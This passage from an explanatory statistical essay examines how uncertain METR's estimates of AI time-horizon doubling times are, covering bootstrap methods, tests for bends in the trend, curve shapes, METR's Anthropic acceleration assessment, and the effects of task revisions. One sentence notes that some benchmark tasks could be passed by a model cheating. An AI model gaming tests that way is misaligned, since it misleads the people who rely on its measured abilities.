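Kwa and colleagues also varied the sources of error separately, redrawing only the tasks, then only the attempts, then only the models. In another test, they tried ten combinations of statistical settings, such as whether to give large task families less weight. In a separate test, they multiplied every task's human time by a random factor, based on how much people's times differ. They applied 10,000 perturbations in each case.

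They plotted the date when the horizon reaches one working month, not the doubling time, and the same error can affect the two very differently. In their example, o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and the doubling time is 218 days, so the horizon would reach a working month 4.8 years after o1's release. If all horizons were really half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later and the doubling time would stay the same. If the doubling time were twice as long, the date would be another 4.8 years later. A source of error that spreads the dates may therefore have affected the height of the line, its slope or both.

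The forecast's 80% interval is about two years wide and centered on mid-2029. A forecast based only on models from 2024 and 2025 puts half the probability in 2027 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in this second forecast because it includes only seven frontier models, the same number as the table used here.

### Adding the sources together without counting one twice

A bootstrap counts measurement error twice if it combines the two kinds of luck by redrawing the tasks, calculating new horizons, and then redrawing the deviations from the line. A model can lie above the line because it was really ahead of its time or because the tasks happened to suit it, and the measured deviation includes both effects.

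For the seven models, the scatter around the line is 0.60 doublings, and the published intervals imply a typical measurement error of 0.49. If the measurement errors are independent, the real leads and lags account for only

√(0.60² − 0.49²) = 0.35 doublings.

A combined bootstrap should therefore redraw the tasks and add random leads and lags of 0.35 doublings. Adding the full 0.60 would raise the total to 0.77 and make the interval 29% too wide.

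This calculation changes if the models share some of their measurement error, because the shared part moves all the horizons up or down together and adds no scatter. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.5, only half of the measurement variance appears in the deviations, and the estimate of the real leads and lags rises to about 0.49.

By contrast, the fitted line absorbs most of any error shared by the 2025 models, so an analyst has to add that error to the slope's uncertainty separately. If the shared error has a standard error of half a doubling, it contributes a standard error of 0.00064 doublings per day to the slope, and the scatter contributes 0.00067. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.00093, which is 13% of the slope, compared with 9% from the scatter alone.

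### A layer for uncertain human times

METR's published intervals treat each task's human time as exact. An analyst can account for error in these times by multiplying each one by a random factor in every bootstrap repetition. METR estimated the size of these factors from tasks that several people had completed. The standard deviation of the factor's natural logarithm is 0.78/√n for a task with n successful human attempts, and 1.05 for a task whose time an expert estimated. A typical error is thus a factor of about 2.2 for a single successful attempt and 2.9 for an expert's estimate.

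The effect of these errors depends on whether they are independent. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, 26 have estimated times. Independent errors of this size would shift the average of those 26 by only about 0.3 doublings. But if the experts share a tendency to overestimate long tasks, averaging over more tasks does not reduce the shift, and a layer of independent factors does not capture it.

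Such a layer also moves the center of the interval. Adding random errors to the human times lengthens the newest horizons on average, as in METR's simulation for Claude Opus 4.6, which makes growth look faster. To avoid this, one can keep the original estimate as the center and use the redraws only for the interval's width, or fit a model that treats the true human times as unknown.

### Corrections for small samples

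Hesterberg argues that the bootstrap is better suited to large samples and the t interval to small ones, the reverse of what many people think. He calculated how often a percentile interval for an average would miss the true value on one side if both the data and the bootstrap distribution are normal. The rate should be 2.5%, but it is 7.7% with five observations, 4.8% with ten and 2.8% with 80.

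His calculations are for averages, but the same two causes also shorten intervals for slopes. The table shows how several corrections affect the doubling time estimated from seven models.

| Method | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|
| t interval | 111 to 181 |
| Redrawn models | about 105 to 160 |
| Redrawn deviations | about 119 to 162 |
| Redrawn deviations, rescaled | about 116 to 167 |
| Redrawn deviations, expanded percentiles | about 111 to 175 |
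| Wild bootstrap | 118 to 166 |
| Wild bootstrap, corrected for leverage | 111 to 181 |

Rescaling multiplies every deviation by √(7/5) before redrawing, which restores the size of the errors. It doesn't account for uncertainty in the scatter itself, so the interval still contains the true slope only about 89% of the time.

Expanded percentiles correct for both problems by moving further into the tails. For an average of n observations, Hesterberg replaces the 2.5% at each end by

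Φ(−√(n/(n − 1)) × t),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t the usual multiplier. A line has two fitted parameters, so for seven models n − 1 becomes 5 and t is 2.57. The result is 0.12%. Out of 10,000 draws, the limits are then the 12th value from each end, and it takes many more draws to locate them reliably. In Hesterberg's simulations this correction greatly improved the coverage for small samples, though it remained poor with only five observations.

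The bootstrap-t performed best overall. It calculates the multiplier from the redraws instead of taking it from a table. Each redraw gives a ratio, which is its slope minus the original slope, divided by the redraw's own standard error. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios replace −2.57 and 2.57. Hesterberg found the method very accurate with normal data, even in tiny samples. With strongly skewed data, it needed about 100 observations to bring the error rate on each side within a tenth of its target, while the ordinary percentile interval needed about 2,400 and the t interval about 4,800.

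With seven models, this method works only if one redraws the deviations rather than the models. When one redraws models, about one draw in 310 contains at most two different models. A line through two models fits perfectly, so the standard error is zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. The method also gives different limits depending on whether one applies it to the slope or to its reciprocal, so one should apply it to the slope and then invert the limits.

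The wild bootstrap suits data whose scatter varies over time. It keeps the size of each model's deviation from the line and changes only the sign at random. GPT-4 1106 always lies 0.94 doublings above or below the line, while Claude Opus 4.5 stays within 0.11. This gives the slope a standard error of 0.00075, compared with 0.00057 when deviations are reassigned freely among models, because the two models with the largest deviations also have the most leverage. The wild bootstrap correctly widens the interval to reflect this uneven scatter, which the standard formula does not account for.

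However, seven signs allow only 128 combinations, and none changes the slope by more than 0.0013, so the interval is still narrow, at 118 to 166 days. The deviations are also too small, especially for GPT-4 0314, which pulls the line strongly toward itself. Dividing each deviation by the square root of one minus the model's leverage corrects for this and raises GPT-4 0314's deviation from 0.74 to 1.22. The interval then becomes 111 to 181 days, the same as the t interval. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two methods make different assumptions about the scatter, but it is some evidence that the t interval is not badly wrong for these data. None of these corrections makes up for the lack of models between November 2023 and February 2025.

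### Records and step-shaped curves

The bootstrap fails for a maximum because a redraw can never contain a value higher than the highest one in the data, although another sample might. This affects trends fitted to record-setting models. If one redraws all releases and then picks the records in each draw, the best model on any date is at most as good as the actual record holder. It is often worse, because the record holder is missing from about a third of the draws. The redrawn frontier is therefore too low, by an amount that depends on how many strong competitors there were at the time. Fixing the list of record holders in advance avoids this but ignores the role of luck in which models set records.

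*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced METR's logistic curve with a step-shaped one that assumes only that success never rises with task length. The ordinary bootstrap gives the wrong spread for such curves, even with very large samples, so Gulyas draws fewer tasks than the set contains. The size of each draw is the number of tasks to the power of two thirds, which would be about 37 for the 228 tasks of TH1.1.

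The choice of curve changed the estimates moderately. Across 18 models released from March 2023 to December 2025, the doubling time of the 50% horizon was 121 days with the logistic curve and 130 days with the step-shaped curve. For the 80% horizon, it was 121 days with the logistic curve and 111 days with the step-shaped curve. The step-shaped curve therefore gave slower growth at 50% but faster growth at 80%. All four estimates fall well within METR's task-based interval.

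### Values that stay the same in every draw

A bootstrap can show only the uncertainty in what it redraws. GPT-2 could not handle the long inputs of METR's testing software, so Kwa and colleagues gave it a score of zero on all HCAST and RE-Bench tasks without running it. They considered this reasonable because the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero on them. The bootstrap cannot show the uncertainty in these assumed scores, because every redraw of them is also zero. The assumption is harmless here, since leaving the scores out had a negligible effect on the results.

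Assumed values matter more when they determine an early model's horizon. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study of models working without written reasoning, estimates that their horizons double every 373 days, with an interval from 167 to 691 days. This equals 0.98 doublings per year, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.19, so the data are compatible with paces that differ by a factor of four.

The early end of that series depends on a floor for the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. If the floor is above their true horizons, the fitted line starts too high and the doubling time is too long. If it is below them, the doubling time is too short. The effect may be large, because both models have high leverage. A bootstrap that uses the same floor in every draw leaves this uncertainty out of the interval, even if it resamples tasks, runs and models. Repeating the analysis with several plausible floors would show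 how much the 373-day figure depends on the floor.

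## Trailing windows and tests for a change of pace

All the intervals so far assume that horizons grew at a constant pace throughout the series. An analyst who suspects a change can fit the line to a trailing window, the most recent part of the series. A shorter window reflects a change of pace sooner but gives a much less precise estimate.

### What a shorter window costs

The slope's standard error is the scatter s divided by √Σ(t − t̄)². If n releases are evenly spaced over a window of T days, the sum under the root is about nT²/12. With r releases per day, n equals rT, so

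SE(b) ≈ s × √(12 / (r × T³)).

Halving the window multiplies the standard error by about 2.8, with a factor of 2 from the shorter time span and a factor of √2 from the smaller number of models. The 95% interval widens by more than that because the t multiplier also rises when there are fewer models. Going from 16 models to 8 makes the interval 3.2 times as wide, and going from 8 to 4 widens it by a further factor of 5.1.

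The benefit is a faster response. Suppose the pace changed at some point inside the window, and u is the share of the window that has passed since then. For evenly spaced releases, the fitted slope is

old slope + (new slope − old slope) × (3u² − 2u³).

When a quarter of the window lies after the change, the fitted slope has moved only 16% of the way from the old pace to the new one. It has moved 50% of the way when half the window lies after the change, and 84% when three quarters does.

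In the next table, the doubling time was 200 days until 180 days ago, when it fell to 100 days. A new frontier model appears every 60 days, and the scatter around the trend is 0.4 doublings.

| Window | Models | Estimated doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 days | 6 | 133 | 84 to 325 |
| 720 days | 12 | 173 | 142 to 220 |
| 1,440 days | 24 | 192 | 178 to 208 |

Only the shortest window's interval contains the current doubling time of 100 days, and that interval is so wide that it also contains the old doubling time. The longest window's interval is narrow but far from the current doubling time, because the formula for the interval assumes that the pace never changed.

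### Four windows on the seven models

The seven-model table allows several start dates, all with the TH1.1 horizons.

| First model in the window | Models | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 7 | 138 | 111 to 181 |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 6 | 113 | 99 to 132 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 5 | 118 | 76 to 257 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 4 | 136 | 67 or more, no upper limit |

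The five models released in 2025 show somewhat faster growth than all seven, with a doubling time of 118 days compared with 138. A difference of about this size between the two slopes would be typical even if the pace had been constant, so it is no evidence of acceleration. The shorter window's standard error is about twice as large. Under the rule for evenly spaced releases, it would have been almost seven times as large, but five of the seven models fall in the shorter window, and they lie closer to their own fitted line than all seven do to theirs.

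The second row is more troubling because moving the start by eight months, which removes one model, gives an interval of 99 to 132 days, and this excludes the 138 days from the full series. The t interval measures how much the slope might vary by chance for a fixed start date. It doesn't account for the choice of start date, which matters more here.

A single uncertain model at the end of the series also has more influence in a short window. Lee notes that because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide (5.3 to 66 hours), the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact. Adding the model to the five from 2025 gives a doubling time of 107 days. If its true horizon were at the low end of the interval, the result would be 146 days, and at the high end 68. With all seven earlier models in the fit, the same uncertainty moves the doubling time only between 117 and 141 days. (The comparison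 is slightly uneven, because METR corrected its measurements between the two sets of results.)

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the same model was slightly above the trend at 50% success, well within its interval, and about on the trend at 80%.

### METR's own windows

With the TH1.1 data, METR published doubling times for three start dates.

| Start of the window | Doubling time (days) | 95% interval (days) | Doublings per year |
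|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | Not given | 1.9 |
| 2023 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 2.8 |
| 2024 | 89 | Not given | 4.1 |

The first row combines two task sets because METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. METR noticed that the combined series looked slightly less straight than the original, as it would if growth had sped up.

The pace more than doubles from the first row to the last, but the rows are not independent measurements, because every model released since 2024 is in all three windows. The last row has no interval. Even with the same margin as the period since 2023, about 20%, its interval would run from 74 to 111 days and overlap with the one above it. The true margin is probably wider, because the window is shorter.

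Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, lies between the second and third rows. It is about 20 days longer than METR's earlier figure of 89 days, but this doesn't show that growth has slowed, because the difference is within the error of either figure and the newer estimate comes from different tasks and later models.

Separate estimates for single years are even less reliable. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, calculated a doubling time of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025, and he cautioned against reading much into the difference. One reason for caution is that both estimates depend on the measurement at the turn of the year, and an error in it moves them in opposite directions. The two figures correspond to 2.0 and 2.7 doublings per year. If the best model at the turn of the year had a horizon a quarter of a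 doubling longer than measured, 2024 would gain that quarter and 2025, counted as a full year, would lose it. The doubling times would then be 164 and 149 days, which removes most of the apparent acceleration. METR's repeated runs imply a random error of about a quarter of a doubling in a single measurement.

### Start dates chosen after seeing the results

Analysts rarely choose a window at random. They look at the chart, notice that the points seem to get steeper from a certain date, and fit a new line from there. The usual interval and p-value are then no longer valid, because the same points first suggested the date and then served to test it. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if nothing had changed.)

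Random errors can make a straight trend appear to bend. If two models in a row happen to lie below the line and the next two above it, growth looks faster from the second model on. A test for a bend at one date fixed in advance, run at the 5% level, gives a false alarm in 5% of straight series. Independent tests at 20 dates would give at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Tests at neighboring dates use nearly the same data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

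The same problem arises when people single out one model. METR found that o3 lay above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. Among twelve frontier models on a constant trend, the chance that at least one has a p-value this low is about 7%, so the result is weaker evidence than if o3 had been the only model anyone might have singled out. One high point could also reflect a one-time jump, after which horizons grow at the old pace.

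In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. Results published since then are a fair test of that suggestion because nobody could have used them to choose the date. The five 2025 models in the table don't settle the question, since their interval for the doubling time, 76 to 257 days, includes the long-run estimate of 207. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 narrows the interval to 82 to 151 days, which excludes 207. But if that model's true horizon is near the low end of its range, the interval becomes 98 to 285 days, which includes 207.

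### A line with one bend

A proper test compares a straight line with a line that bends once:

log₂ h = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − c).

The slope is b before day c and b + d after it. The two parts meet on day c, so horizons can start growing faster but cannot jump. If d is zero, there is no bend. The test has four steps:

1. Fit a straight line and record its sum of squared deviations, S₀.
2. Fit the bent line for every possible date c and record the sum S(c).
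3. For each date, calculate F(c) = (S₀ − S(c)) / (S(c) / (n − 3)), which measures how much the bend improves the fit compared with the scatter that remains. Keep the largest value.
4. Simulate many straight series with the same release dates and a realistic scatter, repeat the whole search on each, and note the value that the largest F exceeds in only 5% of them. This is the threshold.

Analysts most often leave out the fourth step. With seven models, the 5% threshold for a bend on a date fixed in advance is 7.7. Searching all dates with that same threshold raises the false-alarm rate to about 18%. If the errors are independent and normal with equal variance, a geometric formula based on Harold Hotelling's 1939 work can replace the simulation. For these seven release dates, it gives a correct threshold of about 21.

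The largest F statistic in the seven-model data is 20.5, for a bend on or before 6 November 2023. Its p-value would be 0.01 if the date had been chosen in advance, but allowing for the search over dates raises it to about 0.05, which makes the evidence borderline rather than strong. A bend in February 2025, where the five recent models begin, has an F of only 0.5.

The result depends on one model, GPT-4 0314. It is the only model before the best bend, so the first part of the line can pass through it exactly. Adding the bend is therefore equivalent to leaving that model out, and the later slope gives the same doubling time of 113 days as in the table above. The line through the other six models implies a horizon of 51 seconds in March 2023, whereas METR measured 3.5 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Either growth was slower in 2023, or errors in the oldest horizons are larger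 than the test assumes. The second explanation is plausible given the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found at 2 to 30 minutes.

### Bends in longer series

A change of pace is easier to test for in a longer series. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fits a straight line and a bent line to METR's record-setting models since 2019. It compares them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes each additional parameter, and finds that the bent line scores better. The post then repeats the comparison several thousand times, leaving out a random 20% of the models each time, and the bent line usually still does better.

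This shows that no single model is responsible for the bend, but it can't replace the fourth step. Any two reduced datasets share most of their models, so a chance pattern in the full data will appear in most of them. BIC's penalty also doesn't fully account for the search when the series is short. In the seven-model data, the bent line's BIC is better by 8.8 points, which usually counts as strong evidence, but the test that allows for the search gives a p-value of about 0.05.

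A commenter with long experience of such fits predicted that the bend's date would be unstable, and the author calculated its distribution. In half of the reduced datasets, the bend fell between late February and early May 2024, but in one out of twenty it fell at or before the start of 2023. The date matters for explaining the speed-up because a bend in the spring of 2024 would have come before any reasoning models. Developers train these models, by rewarding correct results, to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

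Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024, about half a year later than the other analysis of that series. It estimates the acceleration at 40%, which would shorten a doubling time of 200 days to 143. Epoch found a larger acceleration, 90%, on its own index, starting in April 2024.

### Judging curves by their predictions

Testing curves on data they were not fitted to also keeps flexible curves from being favored just because they are flexible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves this way, including a straight line, a line with at most one bend, a quadratic curve and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. For METR's series, Epoch first fitted the curves only to models released up to January 2024. It measured each curve's error on later results, added the next model and refitted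 the curves, repeating this to the end of the series. The main criterion was the average error over the six months after each cutoff.

Epoch applied the procedure to four measures. On three of them (its own index, the logarithm of METR's horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), curves with acceleration predicted better than a single straight line since 2023. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate.

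The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. But the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could easily have gone undetected. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train models on the results. The acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

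When developers release more models, the recent part of the series has more points and gets more weight in a fit, including a fit to a trailing window. To address this, Epoch also ran a variant that replaced the models' points with one value for each day, interpolated between successive records. The main conclusions stayed the same.

### Jumps that look like faster growth

Epoch's best-predicting curve has both a jump and a steeper slope, and a trailing window cannot separate the two. Suppose horizons grow at a steady two doublings a year, but a new training method adds one extra doubling at once. A one-year window with the jump in the middle gives a slope of 3.5 doublings a year, so the doubling time appears to fall from 183 days to 104. A year later the jump has left the window, and the estimate returns to 183 days. An analyst who compares the two estimates will wrongly conclude that growth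 has slowed.

Even a longer series can leave it unclear whether the pace has changed if it includes few models after the jump. Anthropic fitted a line to its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 on its own version of the Epoch index and found a pace of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of schedule. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but weaker model, was only one point above it. One model far above the line could be the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump, and distinguishing the two requires results from later models.

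### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure a recent change of pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They had access to unreleased models' benchmark scores and to data on computing power, and they interviewed about 15 employees.

METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR wrote in its report that the company "appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year" as in the two years before (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's overall judgment is more cautious. It thinks the pace is likely about twice that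 of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times.

Index points have no meaningful doubling time, but the ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on where the index's zero is set. A ratio of 1.9 means that gaining a given number of points now takes 47% less time than before, with an interval of 33% to 64%. This still assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point further down, an assumption Lewis objects to in all such comparisons.

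The choice of October 2025 affects the interval. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe how Anthropic calculated a similar ratio for Claude Mythos Preview by splitting the series at an earlier model and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. If the split is chosen by looking at the same scores, the ratio will tend to be too high and its interval too narrow. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 allows for some error of this kind.

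The ratio also depends heavily on the earlier period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal pace was 25% faster than in the baseline, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5. METR lists the index's focus on checkable tasks as another reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR may also have underestimated it, since some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months.

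The main new evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. METR's figure includes them, which is why it is higher than the ratio of 1.7 given in Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers these models decisive. He writes that the public models alone could be explained by a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models do not fit this explanation.

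Unreleased models have no release date, so a fit may date them by the end of their training instead. If it dates older models by their release, growth looks faster than it was. For example, if models are usually released two months after training ends, a year's progress appears to take only ten months, and the pace appears 20% faster. All models in the fit need the same kind of date.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, and Infobae reports its estimate as about 80%, with great uncertainty. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and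 because faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Readers can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's team also disagreed about how to interpret the data. The finding applies to only one company and one index. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's because it contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the upper end of Epoch's. Epoch AI describes the trend for the best models from all companies as a straight line since September 2024, rising 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A company that was behind can speed up as it catches up, even if the overall frontier doesn't.

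### Four curves that fit equally well

Growth can depart from a straight line in ways other than a bend. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss fitted four curves to the TH1.1 results: a straight line, a quadratic curve, a power law and an S-curve that levels off. He estimated the tasks' difficulty and the models' ability together, instead of fitting a line to horizons that had already been estimated. All four curves fitted about equally well. Their scores on a standard measure of how well each predicts observations left out of the fit differed by at most about six points.

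Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months comes only from the straight line, because the other three curves have no single doubling time. The interval around that estimate therefore leaves out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. That uncertainty is small for the past but large for the future. Moss calculated when the horizon would reach 125 years of human work, a threshold taken from a forecast of when AI could take over programming.

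| Curve | Average date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (constant doubling time) | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The S-curve almost never reaches the threshold. The average dates from the straight line and the quadratic curve differ by two and a half years, which is more than the distance from the straight line's average to either end of its interval.

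The power law can describe growth that is slower or faster than exponential, and Moss found no support for slower-than-exponential growth. He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date stayed where his initial assumptions had put it, so the data contained no information about that date.

A METR researcher replied that the series goes back to 2019 and that the more strongly curved shapes probably wouldn't fit the early models. Moss then repeated the analysis with TH1 results for the older models. The scores moved even closer together, to within about three points. The longer series also had a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no smooth curve fit well. He did not fit a line with a bend, the natural candidate.

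### The argument for a leveling-off

Ge and colleagues argued the opposite in February 2026. By then Claude Opus 4.5 had exceeded the ceiling of their S-curve, and their fitting method explains much of why that ceiling was too low. They minimized squared errors in minutes rather than in logarithms. A 30% error is 52 minutes for the longest horizon in their data, 173 minutes, but less than two minutes for GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes. After squaring, the first error counts about a thousand times as much as the second. The fit therefore depended mostly on the last few models and very little on the earlier ones, which provide most of the evidence for exponential growth.

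The second model treats a model's horizon as the product of a base capability from general training and a gain from reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve. While both are in their early, exponential phase, their growth rates add. If one factor doubles once a year and the other twice a year, the product doubles three times a year, or every four months. The doubling time lengthens to that of the factor still growing when the other levels off, and shortens when a new factor appears. A long exponential trend can therefore come from several technologies that each level off, as long as new ones keep arriving.

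In their fit, base capability passed its steepest point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its steepest point on 6 June 2026. An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling, so the gain from reasoning could at most double after that date. This model typically missed the measured horizons by about 14 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential curve and 5 minutes for the simple S-curve that had already failed.

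Later results are evidence against a leveling-off in this period. In November 2026, METR measured a horizon of 27 hours on its newer tasks, about nine times the longest that Ge and colleagues had used. This doesn't refute their more general argument that growth will slow if new technologies stop arriving. They said they considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were.

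### One doubling time for a changing pace

If growth isn't exponential, the doubling time changes from day to day. On any given day, it is one divided by the slope of the curve. A line fitted to a whole window gives a single average slope. If the pace changes steadily and releases are evenly spaced, this average is exactly the slope in the middle of the window, so a doubling time from a two-year window describes the pace of a year ago.

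Other curves make the average harder to interpret. If horizons rose by the same number of minutes every year, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the dates of the first and last model. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 110 days, infinitely many doublings would fit into the next 1,100 days. Such a curve can describe a few years of data, but it has to fail before the 1,100 days are over.

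Even a mild acceleration can make a forecast too low. If the pace rises steadily from two to four doublings a year over a two-year window, the fitted line gives three doublings a year, or a doubling time of 122 days, while the true doubling time at the end of the window is 91 days. If the acceleration continues, horizons double 4.5 times in the following year. A forecast from the fitted slope predicts only three doublings, so the horizon at the end of that year is 2.8 times as long as predicted.

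## What happens to the estimate when past results are revised

A published doubling time can change because developers release new models or because someone recalculates the horizons of old ones. Only the new models are evidence about recent progress. A recalculation can make the whole trend steeper even in a month with no releases.

The effect of revising past results is easily confused with the effect of adding new models. On 20 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to its chart. akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal log of AI forecasts, recorded that METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had fallen by 43 days, from 165.3 to 122.6. The 165.3-day estimate came from TH1, and METR had already published a TH1.1 estimate of 130.8 days in January. Only the remaining eight days of the fall came in February, when METR added five models.

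Doublings per year are the best unit for dividing the apparent speed-up between the new task set and the February models, because slopes, unlike doubling times, can be added. Changing the task set raised the estimate from 2.21 to 2.79 doublings per year, and adding the February models raised it to 2.98. The new task set therefore accounts for about three quarters of the apparent speed-up.

### What METR has changed

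The largest revision came with TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and changed 53. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new human time, and 13 both. Most of the faults were confusing descriptions, errors in scoring programs, or tasks that a model could pass by cheating. METR carried over the other 102 tasks unchanged, and they make up fewer than half of the 228 in TH1.1. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of those with a measured human time fell from six to five.

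METR switched its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. This seems to have mattered much less. METR ran three models on the new tasks with both programs. The horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect for o3, 56 and 57 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6 and 5 for GPT-4o. The switch also can't have caused the 35% fall in GPT-4 0314's horizon, because METR tested that model on the new tasks with Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew it. METR attributes most of the revisions to the change in tasks and to random variation between runs.

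The third change, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake in the curve fitting and lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The fourth, in November, was the move to TH2, whose longer tasks mainly affect the strongest models' horizons.

METR can apply a new formula, or a revised human completion time for a task, to the attempts it has stored, including those by models that have since been withdrawn. But new tasks require new attempts, and nobody can run the withdrawn models. This is one reason TH1.1 covers fewer models than TH1.

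### The correction of 3 March 2026

METR had meant to choose each model's horizon h and steepness β to make its observed passes and failures most probable. Until March, its program instead maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β², with C = 10.

The log-likelihood measures how well the curve fits the attempts. The second term penalizes steep curves. Analysts often use such a penalty, called regularization, to keep a fit from taking extreme values, but here it made every curve slightly too shallow. METR fixed this by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

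A shallower curve moves the 50% point to longer tasks for strong models and to shorter tasks for weak ones. If a strong model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, a fitted curve through that point crosses 50% at 5.7 hours with a β of 0.8. With a β of 0.7, the curve declines more slowly and crosses at 7.2 hours. If a weak model passes 20% of ten-minute tasks, the same change in β moves the crossing from 1.8 minutes down to 1.4. The penalty therefore raised the horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, which made growth look too fast.

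Claude Opus 4.6 shows the size of the effect. akimakimov's log gives its horizon before the correction as 870 minutes. Afterwards it was 11 hours and 59 minutes, or 719 minutes, a reduction of 17%. Adding the model to the seven in the TH1.1 table gives a doubling time of 131 days with the first value and 133 with the second. If the fit starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time goes from 100 to 107 days. (The true effect also depends on how much the correction lowered the other recent models.)

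The uncorrected values were most misleading over the shortest periods. akimakimov calculated a "local doubling time" of 49 days from GPT-5.2 (394 minutes) to Opus 4.6, released 56 days later. Correcting only the Opus 4.6 value would raise this to 65 days. If the correction had lowered both models' values by 17%, the doubling time would still be 49 days.

### A line through the revisions

For a fixed set of models and dates, the least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the logarithms, and the weights depend only on the dates. The change in the slope is therefore equal to the slope of a line fitted to the revisions themselves:

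b(new) − b(old) = Σ(t − t̄) r / Σ(t − t̄)², where r = log₂(new horizon / old horizon).

A revision that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the estimated doubling time. The estimate gets shorter if the factor increases with release date and longer if it decreases.

The next table applies the formula to the seven models. The last column shows how much each revision adds to the slope.

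| Model | Days from average date | Revision from TH1 to TH1.1 (doublings) | Effect on slope (doublings per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | −625 | −0.63 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4 1106 | −388 | −1.24 | +0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +88 | +0.10 | +0.00 |
| o3 | +139 | +0.36 | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4 | +175 | +0.23 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | +252 | +0.63 | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +361 | +0.15 | +0.02 |

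Together, the effects add 0.55 doublings per year, raising the slope from 2.10 in TH1 to 2.64 in TH1.1 (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). The doubling time therefore falls from 174 to 138 days.

All seven revisions raise the slope, but the two GPT-4 versions account for 74% of the total increase. The doubling time would have fallen to 146 days if METR had revised only those two, and to 163 days if it had revised only the five later models. The revisions to GPT-5 and GPT-4 0314 were equal in size and opposite in direction, but the GPT-4 0314 revision had two and a half times the effect on the slope because that model's date is much further from the average.

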